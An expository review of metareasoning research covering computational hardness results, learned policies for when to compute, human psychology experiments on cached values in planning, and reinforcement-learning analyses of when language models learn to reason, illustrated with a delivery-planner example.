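*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves results of this kind about three ways of allocating thought. The first concerns an agent with several problems and limited time. In the paper's example, a newspaper company has from midnight until five to improve its delivery trucks' routes in three cities. It does best to spend three hours on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With one more hour, it should instead spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4. The problem is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the last, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that algorithms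 often have a setup phase that brings no improvement, and their solutions may start to improve again when they switch to a new technique.

In the second problem, an agent has to decide which options to evaluate before it chooses one. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig at all. Gold is worth the most but is the least likely to be there. If the robot has time for two tests, it should test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. After finding silver, it doesn't need to test for copper, because copper is worth less. Finding the best first test in problems like this is NP-hard, even when any option can be evaluated in one step and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

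The third problem is to identify an unknown thing by choosing among tests, and it is PSPACE-hard. For example, a robot might come to a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one test, it should find out whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening. In all three problems, the best first step of deliberation may depend on how many steps will follow.

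These results apply to the worst cases, and many actual decisions are much easier. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that agents cannot always carry out the policies that decision theory recommends, but they do not regard the results as an argument against metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason). One remedy they suggest for future research is meta-metareasoning, to control the metareasoning.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, proved a theorem that sounds more hopeful. It concerns agents such as a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment, the rover can run its planning program for one more step or follow its current plan. If running the planner to the end takes n steps, deciding optimally between these options takes at most some fixed power of n steps. This is compatible with the earlier hardness results because Conitzer and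 Sandholm's robots choose among many tests whose results they cannot predict, while Lin's rover only decides whether to continue with a single planner, and the theorem assumes that it knows in advance how that planner will behave.

If the fixed power is two, a planner that takes a million steps could still require a trillion steps of metareasoning. Lin concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical, partly because the proof sets up the rover's problem by running the planner until it finishes, and by then the rover no longer needs to decide whether to run it. Real agents also don't know in advance what their planners will do. Finally, the rover must decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. This is a meta-metareasoning problem, and Lin observes that it leads to an infinite regress.

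Lin's solution was an approximation in which the program treats each round of thinking as the last and assumes that it will improve the estimates by no more than the previous round did. In a simulated grid with changeable winds, this beat several simpler policies, such as planning for a fixed time and then acting. In another grid, the wind usually blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. There the program sometimes thought for too long and got stuck, while thinking for one to three rounds and then acting was nearly optimal. Trying to predict the effects of several rounds of thinking gave poor results because the errors accumulated, so more careful metareasoning can be worse as well as slower.

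### A policy learned in advance

An agent can also do most of its metareasoning before it has a decision to make. Callaway and colleagues developed a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search, which learns a formula for estimating the value of any computation:

VOC(c, b) ≈ w₁ · VOI₁(c, b) + w₂ · VPI(b) + w₃ · VPIₛ(c, b) − w₄ · cost(c)

VOI₁ is the expected gain from performing only the computation c and then acting. VPI, the value of perfect information, is the expected gain from learning the whole truth before acting. VPIₛ is the expected gain from learning only the truth about the things c is relevant to. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the gain from the best course of reasoning lies between VOI₁ and VPI. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and determine where in this range the estimate falls, and w₄ allows for the penalty for later computations. During training,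 a search program tries different sets of weights on thousands of simulated decisions and keeps the set that earns the most reward after subtracting the penalties for computation.

The results were close to optimal wherever the researchers could calculate the optimum. When choosing among two to five options of unknown value, the learned policy earned 99.1 percent of the best possible score. A policy of always thinking for as long as possible earned less than a third as much. The method also did better than a standard deep reinforcement learning program trained on more than five times as many decisions.

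Callaway and colleagues then counted the time spent on choosing computations. They imagined an emergency manager who has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers serious damage. Simulating the damage to one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while the learned policy chose the next city to simulate in one to three milliseconds. Even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, metareasoning would leave time for at most one fewer simulation. The policy also led to better evacuations than dividing the simulations evenly.

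This is an example of steps 4 and 5 of the regress argument. The program does not reason about its weights while it works, and it has those weights because they earned the most in training. But a stored rule of reasoning need not be rigid. Unlike the planner's fixed limit of five routes, the weights multiply quantities that the program calculates afresh. When only one road is open, even perfect information is worthless, so the estimated value of every computation is negative and a planner using the learned formula stops at once. A devaluation test on thinking that removed the benefit of comparing routes would therefore expose the fixed limit but not the learned formula.

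The formula can still go out of date. In the share problem, the version that best fitted the true values relied mostly on VPI when the penalty per computation was 0.001, and entirely on VOI₁ when it was 0.1. So an agent that learned its weights under a low penalty may have the wrong ones after the penalty rises. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of its own computations. The researchers, not the program, decided how many sets of weights to try, so someone still had to decide when to stop during training.

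### Counting the levels in minutes

Suppose the delivery van loses ten minutes a day to bad routes if it leaves without planning. One minute of planning reduces this loss to four minutes. If the planner spends another half minute choosing how long to plan, the loss falls to three minutes, and a further half minute spent deciding how to make that choice reduces it to 2.9.

| What the planner does | Minutes spent reasoning | Minutes lost on the road | Total |
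|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans the route | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Also chooses how long to plan | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Also chooses how to make that choice | 2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Two levels of reasoning are best because the third takes thirty seconds and saves only six. A planner that had these figures could justify stopping at the second level.

It is less clear how the planner could know them. It could find the 2.9 by running the third level, but then it would already have spent the half minute. It could calculate what the third level would save, but that would be more reasoning about reasoning. Otherwise it has to rely on how much the third level helped in the past, which is a cached value for a computation rather than for a turn in the road.

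Such values are harder to learn for the higher levels than for the lower ones. Suppose that traffic makes the daily loss vary with a standard deviation of five minutes, that the planner tries one method each morning, and that a difference counts as clear when it is twice its standard error. The planner then needs about eight mornings of each method to see that planning beats acting at once. It needs about 1,250 mornings of each, or nearly seven years in all, to see that two levels beat three. For most of that time it will have little evidence for its highest rules, and may keep them because they happened to do well early on.

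Returns also may not diminish with every level. A fourth level, for another half minute of reasoning, might lead the planner to a much better algorithm that cuts the time lost on the road to half a minute. The total would then be three minutes, the best so far, but a planner that stops adding levels when the total gets worse would never discover this. Higher-level reasoning also does not have to happen every day. If an hour spent once on improving the planning method saves six seconds each morning, it will have saved as much time as it took after 600 mornings. Whether to spend the hour depends on how long the firm will keep using the planner, which the planner would also have to estimate.

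### Rules that need no further reason

Perhaps the planner is entitled to stop without being able to show that it should. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that people should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that satisficing raises the same questions. Someone booking a hotel this way might take the first room under $150 that is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. But she needs a way to set the price limit, order her search and decide when to lower her standards, and people often deliberate about these things.

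Thorstad's own answer is to assess each level separately. How to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating are different questions, and each has its own best answer. A person faces only the questions on which she has options, which may mean just the first few levels. At the twelfth level, the best thing to do may be nothing, because any reasoning there would be too costly and unreliable. This comes close to denying that there is a regress problem, a possibility that Holly Smith raised in the title of her 1991 essay *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?*

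Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle to show that good decisions about thinking can lead to bad thinking. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They take longer and feel less sure of their answer than people who see a version without the trap, so they seem to notice some risk of error. Thorstad argues that letting the quick method run may still have been rational, even though the method and the answer were both wrong in this case, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. According to a view he describes as increasingly popular, feelings such as this uncertainty do much to control thought, without any explicit reasoning about reasoning.

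Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have a related answer, that at least one principle applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes about it. If either answer is correct, a rule can be the right one to follow without a further rule to justify it. Neither answer explains how an agent comes to have the right rule, and neither bears on whether the agent could later come to value the rule for itself. The miser had good reasons for wanting money at first, but he still came to want it for itself.

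A designer can end the regress more simply by building in a rule that the agent cannot change. AlphaGo's developers chose the procedure that adjusted its networks during training, and the program had no way to evaluate it. Lin's assumption that each round of thinking is the last is also a built-in rule, as is Callaway and colleagues' choice of quantities for their formula. Such a rule stops the regress, but whether the stopping point is a good one depends on how well the designer foresaw the agent's circumstances. The agent also never adopted the rule as a means to its own ends, so step 5 does not apply to the rule.

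### Is there a rule that the agent never examines?

Wherever the regress stops, the agent relies on some rule that it is not examining at the time. But as the planner's Sunday tests showed, the agent may still examine every rule at some point. Similarly, a depot can have at least one driver off work every day of the year even though no driver is off all year.

The planner can also examine the rules behind its tests. Suppose it has three rules: compare five routes, test that limit by replaying old deliveries with other limits, and use one week of deliveries for each test. In March it tests the limit with a replay. In April it tests the replay method by using a different limit on alternate days and checking whether the replay predicted the results. In May it checks whether four weeks of deliveries would have led to better settings than one. Each month it takes something for granted, but by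 June it has examined all three rules. It did not need an endless series of higher levels, because it could apply the same abilities to different parts of itself in turn.

On this view, an agent has to judge its own way of thinking with the best thinking it currently has, because it has nothing else to judge with. No rule is exempt, and a rule used to judge others last month may itself be under review this month. The outermost rule at any given time has had the least scrutiny, and examining it only puts another in its place, but this does not identify any rule that will stay outermost.

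A more serious worry is that rules tested against one another may all pass despite a shared mistake. If the planner replays old deliveries on a map that leaves out a new bridge, the limit of five and the replay method may both pass every test, although a better route has been available all along. Trying different limits on real roads would not help if the planner still takes all its routes from that map. Taking turns therefore corrects a mistake only if some test uses evidence that the mistake has not already affected, such as a driver's report of the bridge.

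A particular agent may still have a rule that it never examines, perhaps because its designer prevented it from doing so or because one of its rules controls which rules it examines. Suppose the planner reviews its rules only after a week in which deliveries have fallen. A rule that wastes ten minutes every day keeps deliveries steadily low but never makes them fall, so the planner never reviews it. The outdated value of 3 for driving past the depot survived in much the same way, because the program never took the action that would have corrected it.

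## Which parts of human planning run on stored values?

Psychologists have to infer people's stored rules from their choices, response times and reports of what came to mind, whereas a programmer can find the delivery planner's rules by reading its code. They usually build a task in which a stored value and a fresh calculation would lead to different choices. The delivery program could store the value of stopping at the depot, the practice of trying the depot route first, or the limit of five routes, and researchers have found something resembling each of these in people. None of these experiments alone shows that a stored value has become an end, because a value can influence someone's thinking without being attached to anything she wants for its own sake.

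### Habits that choose the goal

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people often choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate the idea with a journalist who has to get interviews every day. Comparing every goal she might pursue that day would take far too long, but getting interviews is always worthwhile, so a stored value can select that goal. She still has to plan each interview afresh, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident.

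To test this, Cushman and Morris had to separate a reward for a goal from a reward for an action. In one version of their task, each trial offers two of four actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Every action also has the same small chance of leading to a green state. Suppose a participant chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands in green and finds a reward there. On a later trial, she has to choose between actions 3 and 4.

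If she plans everything, the reward in green gives her no reason to prefer either action, since both are equally likely to lead there. If she stores values only for actions, the reward raises the value of action 1, which is not available. But if she stores a value for the goal of reaching blue, the reward raises that value, and she becomes more likely to choose action 3. People showed this last pattern in several experiments. They gave the goal credit for a reward it had not produced, then used their knowledge of the task to pick a different action that served the same goal.

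A delivery program with this design would keep its stored value of 8 for the depot but work out each morning how to get there. If snow blocked the usual road, it would find a detour without checking whether the van needed fuel. The finding therefore concerns the stored value of the depot itself, which can persist in a system that also plans. It also means that taking unfamiliar steps towards a thing is weaker evidence that someone wants it as a new end, for its own sake, rather than pursuing it out of blind habit. She may instead have a stored value for the goal and a good planner to pursue it.

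A habit could come from stored values, but it could also be a chain of actions that a goal-directed process selects as a unit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) tested the second explanation in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) ran two experiments that could distinguish the explanations, and found that people use both stored values and chained sequences.

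It is also unclear whether a rewarded goal becomes as rigid as a habit. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, showed 86 people a field of moving coloured shapes. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to report the main colour, the main shape or the direction of movement. For each person, correct answers earned a reward 85 percent of the time under one rule and 15 percent of the time under the other two. After almost 600 trials and a six-minute break, the participants did another 192 trials, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

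Participants remained more accurate and about 1.7 percent faster on the rule that had paid well. The difference in accuracy was small, equivalent to a rise from 74 percent to just under 77 percent. Ballard and colleagues found no difference between the rules in how much people improved with practice, which counts against the explanation that the rewards had sharpened their perception of, say, colour. They also found no reliable sign that people did worse on the other rules when these alternated with the well-paid one, which would be expected if a habit were pulling them back to it. The instructions for the unrewarded trials still asked people to try their hardest, so someone who did well on the old rule was doing what the task required, whereas a rat that presses a lever for spoiled food has no such reason to continue.

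### Which options come to mind

*Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) proposes that stored values bring a few options to mind and that people then use planning to choose among them. The paper reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States.

They first used simulations to show why this arrangement would make sense. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the present situation takes one unit, and carrying it out takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action has time to carry out only the best one, once. An agent that relies only on its stored values can act 41 times. If it evaluates the five actions with the highest stored values before each choice, it can act 34 times, and its choices will usually be better. In the simulations, the best number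 of actions to evaluate before each choice was between 2 and 12, unless the stored values were a perfect guide to the present situation, when it was best to evaluate none.

In the first experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the dentist's orders. The 185 people in the analysis rated 66 percent of the listed foods above the midpoint for general liking and 13 percent below it. For suitability, they rated 49 percent above and 33 percent below. But they rated 85 percent of their final choices above the midpoint for suitability and about 3 percent below. Once a food was on the list, people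 were no more likely to choose it if they generally liked it more.

Another version tested whether people simply think of the foods they eat most often. In it, 105 people also rated how often they ate each food. General liking predicted which foods came to mind almost three times as strongly as frequency did. However, people gave these ratings afterwards and from memory, which weakens them as evidence of cached values.

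Later experiments avoided this problem by giving people new values to store. Participants chose between pairs of months 132 times, and in doing so learned how many points, from 1 to 12, each month was worth. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers stressed that the points had nothing to do with this new question. Even so, months worth more points were more likely to come to mind. In the first of the three experiments with this design, the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 40 percent higher than the odds for a 1-point month, according to the fitted model. The points had no detectable influence on which month people finally chose from those they had thought of.

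This amounts to a devaluation test on the depot-first order. People knew the points no longer brought any benefit, but the points still affected which options they considered. A test that looked only at the final choices would have missed this. But if a person thinks of a month automatically and then rejects it on its merits, they don't want to choose it for its own sake.

Another explanation is that people remember extreme values better, whether they are good or bad. The very worst months did come to mind somewhat more often than those just above them. Morris and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment, with 1,787 people in the analysis, in which half the participants learned months that lost between 1 and 12 points. If extremity were the whole explanation, these participants should have thought most often of the months that lost the most, but they did not. Across both groups, higher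 values made a month more likely to come to mind, though within the losses group value had no clear effect in either direction. The researchers suggest that the effects of high value and extreme value may have cancelled out, or that only gains influence what people think of. The evidence for the depot-first order in people is therefore stronger for things that have been rewarding than for things that have only been less bad than the alternatives.

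Morris and colleagues also asked people to name the meal they would least want someone to cook for them. If people could search for meals by how much they liked them, as a car buyer can search for cars above or below a certain price, they should have found it as easy to think of bad meals as good ones. Instead, liked foods came to mind during the search for a bad meal over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a good one. This may be because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike. A version that used months instead of foods removed this imbalance and gave a weaker result in the same direction. That result was significant in only one of the two batches of data when each was analyzed separately, and the researchers call it preliminary.

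### How far ahead people plan

Someone who considers an option may still not work out all its consequences. The delivery planner could calculate the first two stretches of a route in detail and use a stored value for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) call this method "plan-until-habit" in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. The agent adds the rewards it expects over a certain number of steps (the depth) to the cached value of the best action in the state it would then reach. With a depth of zero it relies on habit alone, and with enough depth it plans everything.

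In their experiment, people made two choices in a row, each between two abstract pictures. Each picture led to its usual destination 70 percent of the time and to a rare one 30 percent of the time. The second choice led to one of four final states, only one of which held a point. The point moved after about five trials on average. A final state that was a rare destination from one side was a usual destination from the other.

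Suppose a participant's first picture leads where it usually does, but her second leads to a rare destination, and she finds the point there. If she plans both steps, she realises that the easiest way back is through the other side, so she switches her first choice on the next trial. If she plans one step and then uses stored values, she has learned that the side she was on is good, so she repeats her first choice. The three depths make different predictions for what she will do after finding a point:

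| Destinations on the last trial (first choice, second choice) | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses stored values | Uses stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual, rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, usual | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare, rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

One group of 15 people had two seconds for each choice, and another group of 15 had 700 milliseconds. Both groups showed signs of planning both steps, more strongly in the group with more time. After rewarded trials, the hurried group showed a stronger tendency to plan one step and then use stored values, a strategy called plan-until-habit. The groups did not differ in this tendency after unrewarded trials. Keramati and colleagues also fitted models with every combination of full planning, plan-until-habit and pure habit. For the first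 choice, the best model for each group mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and left out pure habit, and plan-until-habit had more weight in the hurried group. These fits do not support Kool and colleagues' later description of time pressure as shifting people to a purely model-free strategy.

At the second choice, only one step remained, so people could either plan it or use a stored value. Stored values had a weight of 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the hurried group. People who relied more on stored values at the second choice also tended to rely more on them at the first.

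Two other explanations fit the results poorly. If people looked only one step ahead, they would have had no preference between the two first choices, because the first step never held a point. If they were repeating rewarded goals, as in Cushman and Morris's task, they would have repeated their first choice after any reward, according to Keramati and colleagues, just like someone who uses only stored values. The comparison between the groups is less secure, because each had only 15 people and the hurried group also did more trials (500 against 350).

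The stored values that people used at the end of their plans resemble the value of the depot. The depth of planning resembles the limit of five, since both determine how much to work out before acting. Keramati and colleagues think of this depth as a hidden decision that depends on the time and other resources available, which would make it more flexible than a fixed limit. But people with 700 milliseconds may not have chosen a depth. They may have started to plan both steps and run out of time, as the delivery planner does when the clock starts the van at eight. In that case they would not need a learned rule for how deeply to plan.

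### Learning which way of thinking pays

People also have to decide whether planning is worth the effort. In several models, the brain first estimates the value of computation, but Kool and colleagues object that this restarts the regress. They propose that people learn from experience how much reward planning and habit have each brought in a particular task, which gives planning itself a cached value. In their model, people then subtract a fixed penalty for the effort of planning and use whichever method has the higher value.

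Their evidence comes from experiments that varied how much money was at stake. In a task where planning earned more than habit did, people planned more on the trials with higher stakes. In an older, similar-looking task, planning brought no advantage, and higher stakes did not change how much people planned. So people were not simply thinking harder whenever more money was involved. The result is also hard to explain with models that choose between planning and habit by their accuracy, since raising the stakes does not make either method more accurate. But it does not prove that people had stored a value for planning, because they might have noticed from the structure of each task whether planning could help.

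Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, developed a more general theory, in which people choose among many strategies by predicting how well each would do on the problem in front of them. They approximate the value of using strategy s on problem i as follows:

VOC(s; i) ≈ E[R | s, i] − E[TC(T) | s, i]

R is the reward the strategy brings, T is the time it takes, and TC(T) is what the person could have gained by spending that time on something else. Suppose a rule of thumb earns 6 points in one second and a careful comparison earns 9 points in five. The careful comparison is better, by 6.5 to 5.5, if a second is worth half a point, but the rule of thumb is better, by 5 to 4, if a second is worth a whole point. A person can learn to predict R and T from features of the problem, such as the number of options, so she doesn't have to try each strategy first.

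In two older theories, SSL and RELACS, people learn how well each strategy generally works. According to Lieder and Griffiths, both can explain how people adapt when all their problems are of one type, but only their own theory can also explain how people switch strategies from one decision to the next when the problems vary. Their 2017 paper, *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, extends the theory to findings about decision-making and arithmetic. It also reports four new experiments in which people gradually learned to make better use of imperfect heuristics. These people seem to have stored something less like a fixed rule and more like a formula whose answer depends on the kind of problem.

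The Learned Value of Computation model applies the same idea to single steps of planning. It learns from experience to predict how valuable each possible step will be, so it covers both the order in which someone considers things and when she stops. *How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that the model matched people's average learning curve but could not fully capture how well they decided when to stop planning, though an extended version did better. Learning when to stop is hard in any case, because a person who stops does not find out what another minute of thought would have shown her, just as the delivery program did not find out the new value of driving past the depot.

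Habits may also help settle these questions. *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* (Mittenbühler, Durach and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's learned habits determine which possible futures they explore and how thoroughly. In a test of one prediction of this theory, people planning routes through a maze used habitual information in much the way the paper's mathematical model predicted. *Habits of Mind* (Éltető and Dayan) suggests that a planner could do this by searching first along sequences of actions it has often used and treating each sequence as a single jump. Both proposals are close to the depot-first order, although Mittenbühler and colleagues' theory also covers when to plan, which the limit of five does not.

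In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration of learned and online metareasoning* (2025), Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum doubt that learning from experience is enough when there are very many possible strategies. In their video game, players cross a grid of moving coloured tiles while following complicated rules about the order of the colours. Players soon found simplifying strategies, such as stepping only on red tiles, which ruled out most routes before they compared any. When the game changed to favour other strategies, the players adapted. A model that combines learned strategies with a limited amount of fresh evaluation best fitted their behaviour, so they did not keep to red tiles merely because that had worked before.

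## How does reinforcement learning teach a model when to think?

People learn from experience when planning is worth the effort, and language models can learn something similar. Before answering a hard question, many models write out long reasoning that may include plans, false starts and checks. Developers strengthen this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and an update makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model reasons or for how long.

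It is not obvious why reinforcement learning should produce reasoning, since a sentence of reasoning earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) works out the conditions under which a learner with no model of the world will still learn to think.

### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado turn an ordinary Markov decision process, with states s, actions a and a discount factor γ, into a thought Markov decision process by adding three things:

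- A set of thought states. A thought state τ is whatever the agent currently has in mind.
- A set of thought actions. A thought action c changes the thought state and nothing else.
- A thought transition function, which gives the next thought state τ′ from s, τ and c.

At each step, the agent takes either a thought action or an environment action. An environment action can change the state of the world and bring a reward, but it doesn't change the thought state. A thought action doesn't change the world and has a reward of 0. The agent chooses its next action using a policy π that depends on both s and τ, so a thought can make a difference only by changing what the agent does afterwards.

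Each thought takes one time step, and the discount factor shrinks all later reward. This is the only penalty for thinking, whereas a metalevel decision process subtracts a penalty for each computation. The discount also applies equally to good and bad thoughts. *ProCredit* (2026) proves that an extra turn which leaves the state unchanged lowers the agent's return by 1 − γ times the discounted reward still to come.

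Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought leads to one definite thought state, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can always reach some positive reward. If rewards could be negative, an agent might think just to put off a penalty. For example, if every action in the world had a reward of −1, the agent would do best to think forever. An observer might conclude that it had come to value thinking for its own sake, when it was only avoiding the penalty.

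They also assume that the world stays still while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for writing text or playing a board game but not for controlling a van sliding on ice. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, the world advances at fixed intervals, and if the agent has not chosen an action in time, a default action takes effect, typically doing nothing.

### When a thought is worth the delay

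To find out when an agent will learn to think, Hanna and Corrado use policy iteration, a procedure that most model-free methods approximate. It alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent works out v(s, τ), the discounted reward it can expect from each combination of state and thought state under its present policy. In the second, policy improvement, it switches to whichever action has the highest value in each combination, assuming that it will follow the old policy afterwards. The values of an environment action a and a thought c are:

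q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)]

q(s, τ, c) = γ v(s, τ′)

The thought has no reward term, so its whole value comes from what the agent does next. Policy improvement selects it over acting at once only if

γ v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every environment action a.

Suppose the old policy acted at once in this situation. Then v(s, τ) equals q(s, τ, a) for the action it took, so γ v(s, τ′) must exceed v(s, τ). Since γ is at most 1, v(s, τ′) must also exceed v(s, τ), which means the agent must already behave better after the thought than before it. With γ = 0.9, it must do at least 11 percent better, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11.

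Suppose the delivery program earns a reward of 1 if every parcel arrives by noon and 0 otherwise. If it sends the van out at once, it succeeds with probability 0.3. If it first recalls the routes that suit the day's weather, it succeeds with probability 0.8. Let γ be 0.9, and count the whole delivery round as one action. Acting at once is worth 0.3 and thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so policy improvement selects thinking. A second thought would have to raise the probability of success above 0.89, because acting after the first thought is already worth 0.8. The program therefore stops thinking when another thought would not improve its chance of success enough to make up for the delay.

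Now suppose practice raises the probability of success without thinking to 0.75. Thinking is still worth 0.72, so the program stops thinking. Thinking would still make success slightly more likely, but not enough to justify the extra step.

The program decides whether to think by comparing two learned values, 0.72 and 0.3, just as the original program compared 8 and 3 at the depot. It never deliberates about whether to deliberate. This fits steps 4 and 5 of the regress argument, because something stored determines whether the agent thinks, and it is there because it led to reward. But the value of thinking is entirely instrumental in this framework, and it falls as soon as the agent learns that the actions after the thought have become less successful. The framework therefore doesn't support step 6, the claim that a stored means can become an end.

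A program that learns by trial and error may also be slow to drop a thought. It may still estimate the value of sending the van out directly at 0.3 when the true value is 0.75, just as it failed to correct its old value for driving past the depot. The true value can rise even when the program never sends the van out directly, because a neural network uses the same parameters to choose routes with and without the thought. Policy iteration avoids this problem by evaluating every action in every situation.

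Such a program also has to try a useful thought before it can learn its value. For problems with a single goal and two thought states, Hanna and Corrado show that thinking lowers an upper bound on the difficulty of learning if the probability of trying the thought multiplied by the probability of success after it exceeds the probability of success without it. In the delivery example, the probability of success is 0.8 after the thought and 0.3 without it, so the program would have to try the thought more than 37.5 percent of the time (0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375).

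### Why the best policy never thinks

An optimal policy in a thought Markov decision process never takes a thought action. Suppose an optimal policy took k thoughts in some state before acting. Its value before the thoughts would be γᵏ times its value when it acted. But the same environment action was available before the thoughts, which had no effect on its consequences. With γ below 1, taking that action immediately would yield the same reward k steps sooner, so the original policy was not optimal.

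Hanna and Corrado illustrate how thinking can emerge and then disappear with a row of ten squares that has a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. At first, it always moves left in one and right in the other. After one round of policy improvement, an agent in the left-moving state thinks by switching to the right-moving state, then walks to the reward. After four rounds, it moves right without thinking when it is near the reward, but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks.

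The agent could use thinking in this way only because its initial policy already contained a good sub-policy, meaning a pattern of behaviour it follows while its thought state stays the same. If it had moved left in both thought states, switching between them would only have wasted a step. In this framework, deliberation is a learned way of calling up stored behaviour rather than a replacement for it, which supports the claim that stored rules remain at the meta level.

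Still, an agent can combine stored skills to produce an answer it never stored. Someone who knows how to add two numbers can add a list of twenty that she has never seen. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks allows the agent to have a separate best action for every situation, including every possible list. A real network has limited capacity, so it may need to think about some problems no matter how long it trains. Hanna and Corrado leave the study of limited-capacity agents to future work.

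### Adding numbers and crossing a grid

Hanna and Corrado apply the framework to a language model by treating the question and the answer so far as the state of the world, and the reasoning so far, which does not count towards the final answer, as the thought state. Each token of reasoning, which is a word or part of a word, is a thought action.

They then tested whether language models do better when they start from a good thought state. They asked 11 open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, to add five four-digit numbers. Each model got 1,000 problems in each of two conditions. In one, the prompt ended with the full sum, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the other, the prompt also included the partial sums, so that only 20018 + 6850 remained.

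No model got more than 7.2 percent of the sums right without the partial sums. With them, accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 percent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5.1 to 96.1 percent, and Meta's Llama-2-7B from 0 to 48.8 percent. These differences are large enough for policy improvement to select the thoughts even with a considerable discount. But the researchers supplied correct partial sums, so the experiment does not show that the models would have produced them unaided, and the researchers did not train the models further to find out. They cite DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to solve mathematics and coding problems, as evidence that reinforcement learning does produce reasoning.

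Hanna and Corrado used reinforcement learning in a second experiment, in which a small network moved around a five-by-five grid. The network could also output A, B or C, none of which affected the grid. They first trained it to imitate an agent that headed for the lower right corner after outputting A and the upper left corner after outputting B, and that switched between the two corners at random. They then rewarded the network only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never practised as a whole.

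The network that could output letters learned this task much faster than an otherwise identical network that could not. Networks without the earlier training never learned it, whether or not they could output letters. The successful network at first spent about 30 percent of its steps on thought actions, but this fell to about 15 percent, or roughly two thoughts per trip. The researchers watched a trained agent output A, go to the lower right corner, output B and go to the upper left.

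The network without letters eventually came to use its own moves as reminders instead. After it had moved down two or three times in a row, its earlier training made it likely to continue to the lower right corner. The network with letters never reached the optimal policy of making the trip with no thoughts. Reinforcement learning removed about half of its thinking, and the two thoughts that remained were useful given what the network had learned.

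### A reward that ignores length

In the delivery example, the program dropped the thought because of the discount. Developers often train language models without a discount (γ = 1). Thinking would then be worth 0.8 in the example, so the program would keep the thought even when direct success reached 0.75. If direct success rose to 0.8, both options would be worth the same, and the program would still have no incentive to drop the thought. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restores an incentive to think less by discounting the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the reasoning.

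*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan et al., 2026) offers a proof that models will overthink if the reward depends only on the final answer. In its simplified setup, a problem requires K pieces of progress. At each step, the reasoner can try to advance, which succeeds with probability p; idle, which stands for activities such as restating and rechecking; or stop and answer. The reward is 1 if the reasoner has made at least K advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, no policy that stops in a finite time on average is optimal. According to the proof, any such policy sometimes stops too early, and a policy that keeps trying until it has K advances would do better.

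The theorem is false as stated, because the policy that keeps trying can also stop after a finite average time. If K is 3 and p is one half, a reasoner that keeps trying until it has advanced three times needs six attempts on average, and it can then stop and be right every time. The proof wrongly assumes that the number of attempts is independent of whether they succeed.

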